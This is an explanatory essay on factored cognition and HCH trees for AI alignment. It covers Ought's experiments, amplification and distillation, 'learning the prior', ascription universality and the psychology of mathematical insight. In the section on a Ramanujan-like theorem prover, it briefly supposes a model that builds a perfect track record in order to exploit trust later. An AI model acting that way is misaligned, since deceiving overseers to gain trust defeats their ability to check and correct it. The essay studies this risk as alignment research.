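The tree has plenty of time in total. If the first half of the book takes a student 100 hours, that is 400 turns of 15 minutes, and a tree with two levels of delegation has 10,101. The tree could also use search in place of some of the student's experience. If the book has proved 100 theorems so far, 100 agents could each check whether a different theorem helps, and the agent with the theorem about odd dimensions might notice that seven is odd. But many exercises need several theorems in succession. There are 10,000 ways to choose two in order and a million ways to choose three, and experience lets the student rule out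 nearly all of them.

A language model that learned linear algebra in training can use those concepts in every call, so this exercise is no longer a good test of a tree of models. The objection still applies to concepts that nobody has developed yet.

### A hundred years in one head

To find out what a tree lacks, Harth compares the worker at the top, who has one hour, with a person who thinks about the same question for a hundred years. Both divide the problem into smaller ones, just as someone multiplying 12 by 17 in their head works out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17, or someone choosing a present asks what their friend's hobbies are. Harth says the worker differs because she can alternate between asking and solving only a limited number of times, and she receives what other people learn on her behalf as text.

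Alternating between asking and answering questions matters because answers lead to better questions. A chess player who has studied several lines of play may realise that one enemy bishop keeps trapping her queen, and then ask how to deal with the bishop, which she could not have asked at the start. Harth's own series began with two wrong questions, and he thinks he would not have found this out without trying to answer them.

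In his simple model of this, each answer increases a person's understanding by a fraction c of what they already understand. If they start at 1, then after t questions:

understanding = (1 + c)ᵗ

Suppose the worker has time for 60 questions, and each excellent answer increases her understanding by 10 per cent. Her understanding grows by a factor of about 300. Suppose the person working alone gains only a thousandth as much from each question, or 0.01 per cent. They need about 57,000 questions to catch up, which takes four months at one question a minute for eight hours a day. After a year at this pace, their understanding has grown by a factor of 40 million.

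Nobody's understanding grows like that for long, since people forget things and run out of good questions. But if progress compounds at all, a limit on the number of rounds can matter more than the quality of each answer.

But a tree can get around this limit. Near the end of her hour, the worker can ask one last subquestion, "Carry on from these notes", and the next worker can do the same. Ought's argument that a tree can run any program relies on such a chain. The number of rounds then depends only on the budget, and the remaining difficulty is what each worker leaves out of the notes. A person who thinks for a hundred years acquires new *primitives*, the mental steps that Harth says people take without conscious work. Someone who needs many examples to learn a primitive can't pass it on in a few pages. Participants in Ought's relay had trouble passing on even ordinary findings.

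The worker could also delegate the choice of the next question. Harth doubts that this helps much, because when he gets stuck he usually lacks a new angle, and he suspects that finding one is most of the work of solving the problem. He was 85 per cent confident that Ought would fail to show that people who each worked for at most 30 minutes could solve the hardest exercise in an unfamiliar textbook. Before he wrote the series, he would have said 50 to 60 per cent. Arguments and introspection changed his mind, so the prediction makes the disagreement clear but adds no evidence.

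### Writing the concepts down

Stuhlmüller tentatively suggested replacing the reader's gradual learning with an explicit record. Agents would translate the relevant parts of the textbook into statements of their meaning and store these as nested pointers. The entry for "eigenvector" would point to the entries for "operator" and "multiple", which would point to others. Agents could then ask whether one proposition implies another, even if the full meaning of each is far too large to fit in a workspace. He said it was not entirely clear to him how to do this.

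Such a record would be slow to use if agents had to open all of it. If every concept builds on three others and the layers go six deep, the full meaning of one concept takes up 1,093 entries, or 18 hours of reading at one a minute. The student handles the concept as a single item, and agents could often do the same by following a note such as "for repeated operations, try eigenvectors". But somebody has to write that note, and learning when such advice works is a large part of what the student does over those weeks.

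Stuhlmüller said that the resemblance to "Good Old-Fashioned AI" was no accident. The nickname refers to research, dominant from the 1950s to the 1980s, that tried to build intelligence from explicit symbols and rules. He described Ought's project as an attempt to succeed where that research had failed. The project's main advantage would be that it could accept computations requiring exponentially many steps, since nobody planned to run them directly.

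That addresses only one of the two common explanations for the failure of symbolic AI, that its programs had too many combinations to search. The other is that people could not write down enough of what they knew, so the programs failed in situations their programmers had not foreseen. More computation supplies the missing knowledge only if the tree can discover it. Stuhlmüller later admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in his examples, which showed people dividing particular problems. To go far beyond human ability, the workers would have to specify general methods for learning concepts and reasoning with them, which he thought harder to get right.

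### Letting a model do the learning

Distillation is another way to bring back learning over time. The workers forget everything after 15 minutes, but a model trained on their answers can build up concepts over millions of examples.

Christiano compared this process in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Go without studying human games. As *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* explains, the program learns to suggest promising moves and to estimate who will win. To choose a move, it uses both in a search of 1,600 steps. It then trains its suggestions to match what the search chose. Better suggestions make the next search stronger, and a stronger search gives the suggestions a better target. In amplification, a model takes the place of the suggestions, and a group of its copies working together takes the place of the search.

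The LessWrong user fig compared this description with DeepMind's paper and found mistakes. The program starts from random play, searches throughout its training, and relies on its own estimates instead of playing games out. Christiano's wording suggests that it learns first and searches afterwards, and that its searches play games out to the end. If anything, the corrections strengthen the comparison. The earlier AlphaGo started from human games and searched only after training, so it had no moving target of the kind that interested Christiano.

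AlphaGo Zero is an example of a long learning process made up of short steps. DeepMind had it play 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and it learned more from them than any single search could have contained. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

But the rules of Go always determined whether the program had won. Amplification has no such outside standard, which is why Yudkowsky compared it with a Go network that improves only up to a limit. A commenter under Christiano's post adds that somebody wins a game of Go even if both sides move at random, so the program can learn from its games however badly it plays. A reply agrees that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than amplification in general, and gives this as part of the reason Christiano and colleagues ran experiments on toy tasks.

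Those experiments partly answer Yudkowsky, because the amplified model stayed accurate without an outside score. But the model started with a correct way to divide each task, so the experiments don't show what happens when the agents also have to develop the concepts they need to divide it.

In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, Alex Mennen (2018) criticizes the metaphor for a different reason. Mennen argues that comparing IDA to AlphaGo Zero tends to blur the difference between how capable a system is and whether it pursues the right goal, because people measure a Go program on a single scale.

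Mathematics is closer to Go than most subjects are, because a proof is either valid or not. A model could therefore try out new concepts and keep those that lead to proofs. On a question such as economic policy, it would mostly learn what the workers approve of. In both cases the concepts would end up in the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, where its supervisors can't read them.

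### Learning the prior

In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) proposed a way to put what a model learns into a form that people can read. Beth Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs. Suppose a group of people don't know what a husky is, but they have labelled photos in which every husky is standing on snow. They want to label new photos, some of which show huskies on grass. A neural network trained on the first set may well learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky". A person would find it much more plausible that the word refers to a kind of dog.

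The proposal uses this human sense of what is plausible. It looks for the written instructions z that score highest on:

log P(z) + Σ log P(y|x,z)

- x is a photo from the labelled collection, and y is its label.
- P(z) is the *prior*, the probability that people give to the instructions before they take the labelled photos into account.
- P(y|x,z) is the probability that people give to label y when they look at photo x and assume that z is true.
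- Σ means adding up the second term for all the labelled photos.

The following table scores four possible instructions, using invented probabilities and logarithms to base 10. The score closest to zero is the best:

| Instructions (z) | P(z) | Typical P(y\|x,z) | Score with 100 photos | Score with 400 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | −30.1 | −120.4 |
| "Huskies are fluffy and look like wolves" | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | −7.6 | −21.3 |
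| "A husky is any dog on snow" | 1 in a billion | 0.99 | −9.4 | −10.7 |
| "Huskies look like wolves, and in this collection they are all on snow" | 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | −5.4 | −6.7 |

With 100 photos, the description of a wolf-like dog scores higher than the snow rule, although the snow rule predicts the labels better. With more than about 145 photos, the snow rule scores higher, because the prior counts only once while the fit counts for every photo. The last set of instructions scores higher than both, since it is reasonably plausible and also accounts for the snow. Even with a sensible prior, then, the text has to express nearly everything that helps to predict the labels, or a strange rule that fits the data better will score higher once there are enough photos.

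People cannot judge every text and photo, so models learn to imitate their judgements from samples. Once the search has found the best instructions, people use them to label a random selection of the new photos, and another model learns from those labels to label the rest. That model only has to handle the kinds of photo it trained on, because people have already generalised from snow to grass.

z is meant to address the textbook problem by serving as a textbook that nobody had to write by hand. The search distils it from more data than any person could study, and each judge needs only the parts relevant to one question. Christiano imagined that z might grow into a library that people would consult with the help of amplification or debate.

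Finding such a text could be very hard. Training can adjust a network's weights in small steps in the direction that reduces its errors, but Barnes points out that there is no such direction to follow when editing a long text. She also doubts that words can convey everything. Dog breeds are probably much easier to teach with examples than with descriptions, and it is even less clear how written instructions could help someone understand protein folding.

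Barnes's alternative is to let z be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". Even a blind person could then sort photos by checking which parts respond to floppy ears or a fluffy coat, without working through the pixels. People could also see whether the part labelled "husky" responded to snow alone, and reject those notes as implausible. But it is unclear whether any set of notes would let people use all of a network's knowledge. Barnes considers the scheme more a research proposal than an algorithm, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats it as an instructive exercise, not a complete plan for alignment.

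In the discussion of his proposal, Christiano came to a similar view of its main weakness. To compete with an ordinary network, z would need to be about as large as the network and might have to look much like its weights. He conceded that the proposal might then be "just a reframing of the original problem". The sceptics can still make a narrower claim, that although a system can learn concepts over a long time, putting them into a text that bounded agents can use may be as hard as explaining a neural network.

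Some evidence suggests that people can learn from networks. Barnes mentions the OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what individual neurons respond to, and says that the team behind it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues published a study of AlphaZero, a related DeepMind program that also plays chess. They searched its network for concepts missing from human play and picked positions to illustrate them. Four grandmasters studied the program's moves in these positions and then did better on new positions of the same kind. This is encouraging, but the study was small. The grandmasters learned from examples and had decades of experience, whereas a worker in a tree might have only a page of text and no background in the subject.

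### Knowing what a theorem prover knows

A tree would not need to rediscover every concept a model has learned if it could find out what the model knows. Christiano calls this condition *ascription universality*. Observers can ascribe beliefs to almost any computation. If a chess program gives up a knight, for example, they may infer that it expects its attack to succeed. Roughly, a tree is ascription universal if, with slightly more computing power than any given program, it is better informed than every belief someone could reasonably ascribe to that program.

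"Better informed" here means that an observer who knew both estimates would rely on the tree's. Suppose the tree puts some quantity X at a, and the program's behaviour suggests c. In a simplified form, the condition is:

E[X | a, c] = a

The left side is the observer's best estimate of X after learning a and c. If the tree gives White a 70 per cent chance of winning and the program's moves suggest 40 per cent, the observer still expects 70 per cent, because the tree already accounts for whatever the program detected. This matters for safety because a model with more knowledge than its supervisors could propose a plan whose harm they can't foresee.

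*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* tests the idea on an imaginary theorem prover that reasons as intuitively as Ramanujan. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. According to the post, explicit steps are enough to verify such results, but there is no reason to expect that those steps could reproduce the intuitions behind the results, since no mathematician after Ramanujan seems to have reasoned as he did.

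Christiano replies that a tree can use an intuition simply because it works. If mathematicians have proved the prover's last 1,000 conjectures, agents have good reason to believe the next one, even if they don't know where it came from. More than this track record is necessary only if the intuition reflects further facts that nobody can check this way.

This leaves a gap, because a perfect record of any length fits two hypotheses equally well: that the prover's statements are always true, and that they are true whenever someone can check them. Christiano would rely on the first being more plausible to begin with. He thinks the second becomes catastrophic only if the prover is earning trust to exploit it later, and in that case the tree needs information about what is going on inside the prover.

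Christiano had assumed that a tree needs only a constant multiple of the computation available to the program. Wei Dai objected that the tree would have to work out how the prover reasons and why this succeeds, which might require disentangling an obscure algorithm and developing new theory. For instance, it might need a good account of *logical uncertainty*, or uncertainty about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The computation the tree needs could then grow much faster than the program's own. If the prover uses a million steps, a tree that needs ten times as many uses ten million, but a tree whose number of steps grows with the square of the prover's needs a trillion.

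Nobody has measured how this overhead grows, and Wei Dai offered the objection as a possibility. Christiano replied to a related question that the tree has to identify the knowledge in a system, which is a narrower task than fully understanding how the system works. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Running a regression is much easier than designing a good linear model by hand, but the resulting model probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks. Linear regression is much simpler than a prover like Ramanujan, whose intuitions might draw on regularities that nobody has noticed.

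For some purposes a weaker condition might be enough. A tree that screens programs for danger could reject any it can't understand within its budget. That would avoid the problem Wei Dai described, but the tree might have to reject the Ramanujan-like prover even if every theorem it had produced so far was true.

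## Sudden insight and mathematical discovery

Even if a tree could use Ramanujan's intuitions, that would not explain where they came from. By his own account, some of his answers just came to him. Psychologists call such a solution an *insight*. It comes suddenly, usually after an *impasse*, when a person has run out of approaches and stopped making progress. A *restructuring*, or new way of seeing the problem, ends the impasse.

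Ormerod and Ross discuss a small example of sudden insight in *Modelling insight as a creative domain*. Matchsticks spell out the false sum II = II + II, and the task is to correct it by moving one match. The puzzle is hard because people expect a sum to have a single equals sign. The solution, which leaves nothing more to work out once someone sees it, is to turn the upright match of the plus sign on its side, giving II = II = II.

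Sceptics argue that a tree can't produce such a step, because nobody can write a subquestion asking for an insight they can't yet describe, and because an insight happens all at once, with no smaller steps to hand out. *Intuition* reproduces remarks by Shah about Ramanujan that express this objection. Ramanujan would hear a very difficult problem, ask himself what the answer should be, decide it was a continued fraction, ask himself which one, and have the answer. Shah commented that this "does not sound very decomposable" and seems to need "magic flashes of intuition".

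But an agent can ask for an insight without knowing what it will be, using an ordinary subquestion such as "Is there another way to look at this?" Like a tacit judgement, an insight is no obstacle if it fits into a single step. The objection therefore holds only if some insights require people to spend much longer than that on a problem, or are so rare that no realistic number of agents would have them.

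### The street puzzle

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* quotes the story behind Shah's example, which is set during Ramanujan's time in Cambridge. His friend P. C. Mahalanobis read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where the house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. The task was to find n and x, given that n is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that as soon as he heard the problem, he knew the answer was a continued fraction.

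The written solution is short. The numbers from 1 to x − 1 add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those from x + 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting the two totals equal gives:

x² = n(n + 1)/2

Multiplying by 8 and rearranging gives:

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

With p for 2n + 1 and q for 2x, this is p² − 2q² = 1, a case of what mathematicians call Pell's equation. If p and q are large, the 1 hardly matters, so p/q must be very close to √2. A *continued fraction* is a standard way to find fractions that come unusually close to a number. For √2 it is:

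√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)))

Stopping after more and more terms gives 1/1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12 and so on, where each fraction p/q leads to (p + 2q)/(p + q). The value of p² − 2q² alternates between −1 and 1 along this sequence, so every second fraction solves the puzzle:

| p/q | Houses in the street, n = (p − 1)/2 | House, x = q/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 17/12 | 8 | 6 |
| 99/70 | 49 | 35 |
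| 577/408 | 288 | 204 |
| 3363/2378 | 1,681 | 1,189 |

Every solution appears in this sequence, so the street has 288 houses and the house is number 204. The numbers on each side of it add up to 20,706.

Each line of this is easy for a worker who knows some algebra, and another worker could check it in minutes. The difficult part is thinking of continued fractions. Without them, the workers could still find the answer by trying all 451 possible values of n to see which one makes n(n + 1)/2 a square. Twenty workers with calculators would need to try about 23 each.

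They might even get from there to Ramanujan's general solution by also trying shorter streets, which would give them solutions with 8, 49 and 288 houses. Dividing n by x gives 1.333, 1.400 and 1.412, and an agent who recognised that these numbers approach √2 would have a strong hint. This route is slower and depends on the puzzle having several small solutions, but no step requires a flash of genius.

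### What Ramanujan already knew

Ramanujan was unusually well prepared for this puzzle. G. H. Hardy wrote in the obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920* that Ramanujan's formal mastery of continued fractions exceeded that of any other mathematician in the world. Mathematicians have used continued fractions to solve Pell's equation since the eighteenth century. An expert could probably reduce the street puzzle to that equation in about a minute, and would then think of continued fractions immediately. Ramanujan's flash of insight therefore looks much like a chess master's recognition of a familiar position.

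The famous story of Hardy's taxi has a similar explanation. Hardy told Ramanujan that he had come in taxi number 1729, which he called a rather dull number. Ramanujan answered that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). The mathematician Bruce Berndt, who worked through Ramanujan's notebooks, found that Ramanujan had recorded this before he came to England. When Hardy asked the same question about fourth powers, Ramanujan thought for a moment and said that he could see no obvious example, but that the first such number, which is in fact 635,318,657, must be very large. He seems to have remembered the answer for cubes, and without such a memory he could offer only a sensible guess.

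Ramanujan also relied on numerical examples more than most modern mathematicians did. One of his discoveries concerned *partitions*, the different ways of writing a number as a sum. There are 5 partitions of 4, 30 of 9 and 135 of 14, and he noticed that the count is divisible by 5 for every fifth number from 4 onwards. A group of people could share the work of calculating a table of these counts, and anyone who read it might see the pattern.

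Ramanujan's intuition was much less reliable when he lacked the relevant concepts. Before he came to Cambridge, he knew almost nothing about functions of complex numbers, which are central to the study of primes. Hardy judged Ramanujan's early work on primes "definitely wrong", including the proofs and many of the results.

People often asked Hardy whether Ramanujan had some special secret. He couldn't answer with confidence, but he believed that "all mathematicians think, at bottom, in the same kind of way". On this view, a tree that includes an expert on continued fractions could have had the idea about the street. Without such an expert, the tree would have to acquire concepts that take years to learn.

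Training doesn't explain everything, though. Many people have studied continued fractions for years without matching Ramanujan's insight into formulas. Hardy could compare that insight only with that of Euler or Jacobi, two of the greatest mathematicians in history. Ramanujan also could not give Hardy a coherent account of how he reached his results, so a supervisor could not have followed his reasoning.

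### Feelings of getting closer

Psychologists study insight with much smaller problems. In one, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake in 60 days, and the question is when they cover half of it. Many people start calculating before they see that the answer is day 59. *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* (Metcalfe and Wiebe, 1987) tested whether people can tell when they are getting close to such an answer.

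In the main experiment, students had up to four minutes for each of five insight problems and five algebra problems. Every 15 seconds they made a mark on a line running from "cold" to "hot" to show how near they felt to the solution. Their ratings rose gradually before they solved an algebra problem, but on insight problems they changed little until the answer came.

The difference was real but less clear-cut than this suggests. Of the 73 students, 39 gave usable ratings. The correlation between type of problem and rise in warmth averaged 0.35. Roughly, this means that when the same student solved an algebra problem and an insight problem, the ratings rose more for the algebra problem about two times in three.

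Before they started, the students also ranked the problems by how likely they were to solve them. Metcalfe and Wiebe compared these rankings with the results, and with how often the whole group had solved each problem:

| | Algebra problems | Insight problems |
|---|---|---|
| Share students expected to solve | 73% | 59% |
| Share they solved | 55% | 34% |
| Correlation of a student's own ranking with the result | 0.40 | 0.08 |
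| Correlation of the group's success rate with the result | 0.60 | 0.77 |

This could make budgets hard to manage in a tree. An agent with 100 calls to distribute would want to give more of them to branches that are making progress, but someone who is a minute away from an insight may give the same report as someone who will never have it. Other people's results are a better guide, since the group's success rate predicted a student's results well, but there is no such rate for a problem that no one has solved.

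Later research casts some doubt on the idea that certain problems require insight. *The Penny Drops* criticises older studies for circular reasoning. Researchers defined insight problems as those that people solve by insight, and then assumed that anyone who solved one had had an insight. Ormerod and Ross cite experiments in which people reported stronger feelings of insight when they solved anagrams than when they solved the classic insight problems. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, people worked out how magic tricks were done and reported an insight in 29 per cent of 971 trials. Some people suddenly reached explanations that others worked out step by step, and warmth ratings did not differ between sudden and step-by-step solutions. The fact that someone solved a problem suddenly is therefore poor evidence that it cannot be solved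 gradually.

Another question is whether a tree should trust an agent who reports a sudden answer. In *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016) gave people four kinds of puzzle and asked after each answer whether they had worked it out or it had come to them suddenly. In one experiment, 38 people looked for a word that goes with three others, such as "apple" for "crab", "pine" and "sauce". Otto's press release for Drexel University, *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, says that 94 per cent of the sudden answers were correct, compared with 78 per cent of those worked out. With scrambled pictures, the figures were 78 and 42 per cent. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports a similar gap among more than 400 people on the same kind of word puzzle, with 63 per cent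 of sudden answers correct and 38 per cent of the others.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that an insight reaches awareness only when the unconscious work is complete, while people who reason consciously can stop early and guess. Participants had about 15 seconds for each puzzle, and answers from the last five seconds were wrong much more often. Ormerod and Ross object that the comparison between insight and analysis is unfair because it counts desperate guesses as analysis. The puzzles also have answers that obviously fit once someone thinks of them. When problems had no clear right answer, people who felt an insight were more confident whether or not they were right. The feeling of insight is therefore most reliable on problems where another agent could easily check the answer anyway.

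### Insight as ordinary search

Some psychologists doubt that insight needs a special kind of thinking. Metcalfe and Wiebe describe a challenge from Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba, who in 1981 gave people the supposedly decisive hint for several insight problems and found that many still could not solve them. If the insight were all that people lacked, the hint should have been enough.

The best-known example is the *nine-dot problem*, in which people try to draw four straight lines through nine dots arranged in a three-by-three square, without lifting the pen. Only about 5 per cent succeed within ten minutes. The traditional explanation is that people assume the lines have to stay inside the square, when the solution requires them to go outside it. But most people who already know this still need several attempts, and many never succeed.

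In 2001 James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed that people search for a solution in the ordinary way and that the problem misleads them about their progress. At each step, people prefer the line that crosses off the most dots, and they accept it if it crosses off at least the required average, the number of dots left divided by the number of lines left.

Suppose someone draws the first line along the top row. It crosses off three dots, more than the required average of 2.25. A line down the right side and another along the bottom each cross off two more, exactly the average needed at each step. Two dots remain for the last line, but no line from the bottom-left corner passes through both. The person discovers only at the end that the approach fails, and still has many similar attempts to try. If the first line is a diagonal, the shortfall appears at the third line.

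This theory predicts, surprisingly, that people will do better if experimenters draw the first line for them inside the square than if the line extends beyond it. Ormerod, Rusconi and colleagues report this result in *Modelling insight*. The line inside the square leads people to fail sooner and look for something new. If the assumption about the square were the main difficulty, the line extending beyond it should help more, because it shows people that they can leave the square.

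Ormerod and colleagues also turned the theory into a computer program. When the program runs out of acceptable lines, it identifies how the lines it has drawn differ in position and length, then tries extending one. Like people, it solved the nine-dot problem in fewer than 5 per cent of runs. It easily solved a version with extra dots that mark where the lines have to turn.

Bounded agents could carry out a search like this, with some proposing lines, others counting dots, and others comparing failed attempts and suggesting what to vary. However, the researchers had told the program which features of a line to examine, and a puzzle about lines has only a few, such as length and angle. Somebody working on an unsolved mathematical problem would first have to find out what is worth varying.

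### Sudden awareness and gradual computation

An idea can enter a person's awareness suddenly even if the brain has been working towards it for some time. Similarly, a computer searching for the factors of a large number may print nothing for an hour and then print the answer, though it was computing the whole time.

Experiments with unnoticed hints suggest that this happens. In a problem that Norman Maier studied in 1931, two strings hang from the ceiling too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The solution is to tie something heavy to one string and swing it. Maier sometimes brushed against a string and set it moving. According to Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018), people often found the solution soon afterwards but claimed not to have noticed the hint. Laukkonen and colleagues also cite three experiments in which hints improved people's performance, in some cases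 fivefold, even though people could not consciously see them. In *Where Does Eureka Come From?*, hints that people could not report made the odds that they described a correct solution as sudden about 1.9 times as high.

The experimenter in these studies knows something about the cause of an insight that the solver doesn't. When a person says that an idea came from nowhere, this is evidence about what they can report, but only weak evidence that the idea had no earlier steps. The studies therefore undermine the claim that insight can't be divided at all, but they are little help in building a tree, because the hidden steps may mean nothing to a worker or a supervisor.

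### Leaving a problem and coming back

In Stuhlmüller's example, an answer arrives suddenly in the shower, after time away from the problem. Psychologists call this time *incubation*. The mathematician Henri Poincaré worked hard on a class of functions, then went on a geological excursion, and saw a connection to a branch of geometry as he stepped onto a bus. A worker who leaves after 15 minutes and never returns to the problem can't have an insight this way.

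Sio and Ormerod's meta-analysis of 117 studies, *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009), found that breaks improve performance by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. With an effect of that size, someone who has had a break does better than someone who has not about 58 per cent of the time. *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a slightly larger average effect of 0.39 across 52 studies. Both averages cover several kinds of creative task. Sio and Ormerod found smaller benefits for insight puzzles than for tasks such as listing unusual uses for an object.

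How much a tree of workers loses depends on why breaks help. One explanation is that people forget the approach that misled them. A new worker starts with this advantage unless the notes contain the same mistake, and a tree could send some workers the original problem without notes. Another explanation is that the brain keeps working on the problem during the break, and a new worker can't replace that work.

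Some of the results fit the second explanation better. Breaks helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand, and less when they did a demanding task during the break. If people only needed to forget, a demanding task should have helped at least as much as an easy one. On word puzzles, an easy task helped more than rest. But these comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways, and the effect is far too small to show that people need breaks to solve such problems.

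Nearly all of these laboratory puzzles take minutes, so a person who finds the right insight usually does so within the time Ought allows each worker. The studies therefore provide little evidence about ideas that come only after months of preparation, which are the sceptics' strongest examples.

### Ten proofs by a machine

Mathematical work by language models might provide better evidence, since it concerns problems that experts have failed to solve for years. Models also write out much of their reasoning, so it should be easier to find where a decisive idea first appeared.

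In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Google said its system explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them, instead of following a single chain of thought. But Olympiad problems have fairly short solutions that the problem setters already know.

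A year later, OpenAI announced solutions to ten research problems. It said that none had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that OpenAI used an internal version of Astra, its next major model, and claims to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem. OpenAI published versions of the results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If the formal statements match the original problems, the Lean versions are strong evidence that the proofs are correct.

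It is harder to tell how the model found them. OpenAI also published a document in which a model reconstructs the steps that led to each proof, based on reasoning the company has kept private. This account could be more reliable than a mathematician's memory because a record of the reasoning exists. But outsiders can't check the account against that record, and a model could describe a neat path to an idea that came from many failed attempts.

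Willison also wanted to see the prompts, which could show how much direction people gave. In a project that Anthropic had announced a few days earlier, its Mythos Preview model searched for weaknesses in cryptography at a cost of $100,000. The prompts for that project included reminders that the researchers wanted hard findings, not "low hanging fruit". Telling a system to reject easy results is a modest contribution, but a factored cognition tree would have to make that sort of judgement itself.

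Without the prompts and the original reasoning, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether one long chain of thought produced each proof, whether many agents shared the work, or whether the model tried many times. A long chain would support the sceptics, and work divided among agents would support factored cognition. OpenAI's results do show that a machine can find ideas that specialists had failed to find for ten years, so whatever insight these problems required did not need a human mind.

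Willison points out that the company also hasn't said how many other problems it tried. If it spent $2,000 on each of 100 problems to solve these ten, each success cost $20,000. That might still be cheap, but it would suggest that the method depends heavily on luck or on choosing the right problems.

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expects a different division of labour. Willison quotes an article about Tao's idea of "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines split up complicated tasks, with people taking the creative parts and machines doing most of the technical work. Such a project could divide a great deal of mathematics into small pieces and still leave the insight to individuals.

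### Guessing in parallel

If an insight is rare but easy to recognise, a tree may not need anyone with special talent, because it can make a very large number of guesses. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in 2023, worked roughly like this. It looked for large sets of points with no three on a line, in a geometry where each coordinate has only three possible values. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

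Each call to the language model was small. The model received a couple of earlier programs for building such collections and wrote a new one. The computer ran it and counted the points, and the better programs were used in later calls. A search took on the order of a million programs, most of them useless, and no call needed the whole history. Because the result was a short program, mathematicians could also read it. In a related problem, they noticed an unexpected symmetry in one of the programs and used it to go further.

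AlphaEvolve, a more general system that DeepMind announced in 2025, found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, the best general one until then, needs 49. Here too, many short calls proposed changes and an automatic test selected the best.

These systems depend on a score that shows partial progress. Suppose that a solution needs several new ideas one after another, and that one guess in 1,000 is right at each stage. The average number of guesses is then:

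| Ideas needed | Agents can check each idea | Agents can check only the finished solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1 billion |

FunSearch is close to the middle column, because a program that finds a few more points is visibly better. The flat ratings of warmth in Metcalfe and Wiebe's experiment suggest that insight problems are often closer to the last column, because people get little sign that they are on the right track until they have the answer.

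Repeated guesses also help only if they differ. Copies of one model share knowledge and habits, so they may all overlook the same idea. Suppose there is a 50 per cent probability that each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the idea, and a 50 per cent probability that no copy can find it. After 5,000 copies have failed, the probability that the copies can find the idea is less than 1 per cent, and another 5,000 attempts would probably be wasted.

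Agents can avoid some of this repetition if each one starts from a different place. The standard classification of mathematics lists about 6,000 narrow topics. A tree with two levels of delegation has enough people to ask a specialist in each topic whether it helps with the street puzzle, and the specialist in continued fractions would say yes. If a problem needs two topics together, there are about 18 million pairs, far more than the million people in a tree with three levels. The list also includes only what mathematicians already know. No agent could have used it to find the mock theta functions that Ramanujan described to Hardy in January 1920, because he had only just invented them.

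## Checking in pieces what was not found in pieces

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A tree that could never have invented mock theta functions might still check a proof about them. Someone who has never heard of continued fractions can check the answer to the street puzzle within minutes by adding up the house numbers on each side.

This gives supporters of factored cognition a fallback, called *factored evaluation*. They can concede that some answers come only from a mind with a large working context, years of training or a sudden insight. Whoever finds such an answer writes out an argument for it, and bounded agents each check one part of the argument. This method still needs the expert, but it would keep the supervision that alignment researchers wanted from the tree. It works only if good answers have arguments made of small steps, and a judge who sees only one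 step can tell whether that step is sound.

### What a formal proof settles

Formal proofs meet both conditions. Each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a checker can verify a line by looking only at that line, the rule and the lines it depends on, however long the proof is.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of text with long computer calculations. After about four years, referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales and 21 colleagues then wrote a formal version, and by 2014 computers had checked every step.

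The formal version took more than a decade of work, so a proof that is short when written for experts can be very long in a form anyone can check. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, as with the machine proofs OpenAI published. Checking a proof also does not show whether the theorem is worth proving. Most questions outside mathematics have no formal version. An argument that a policy will reduce poverty consists of steps that are only likely to be right, and people have to judge them.

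### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought tested factored evaluation on arguments of this informal kind in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a review from film critic Roger Ebert's website and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges who had not read the review saw one step each and estimated how likely it was to be right.

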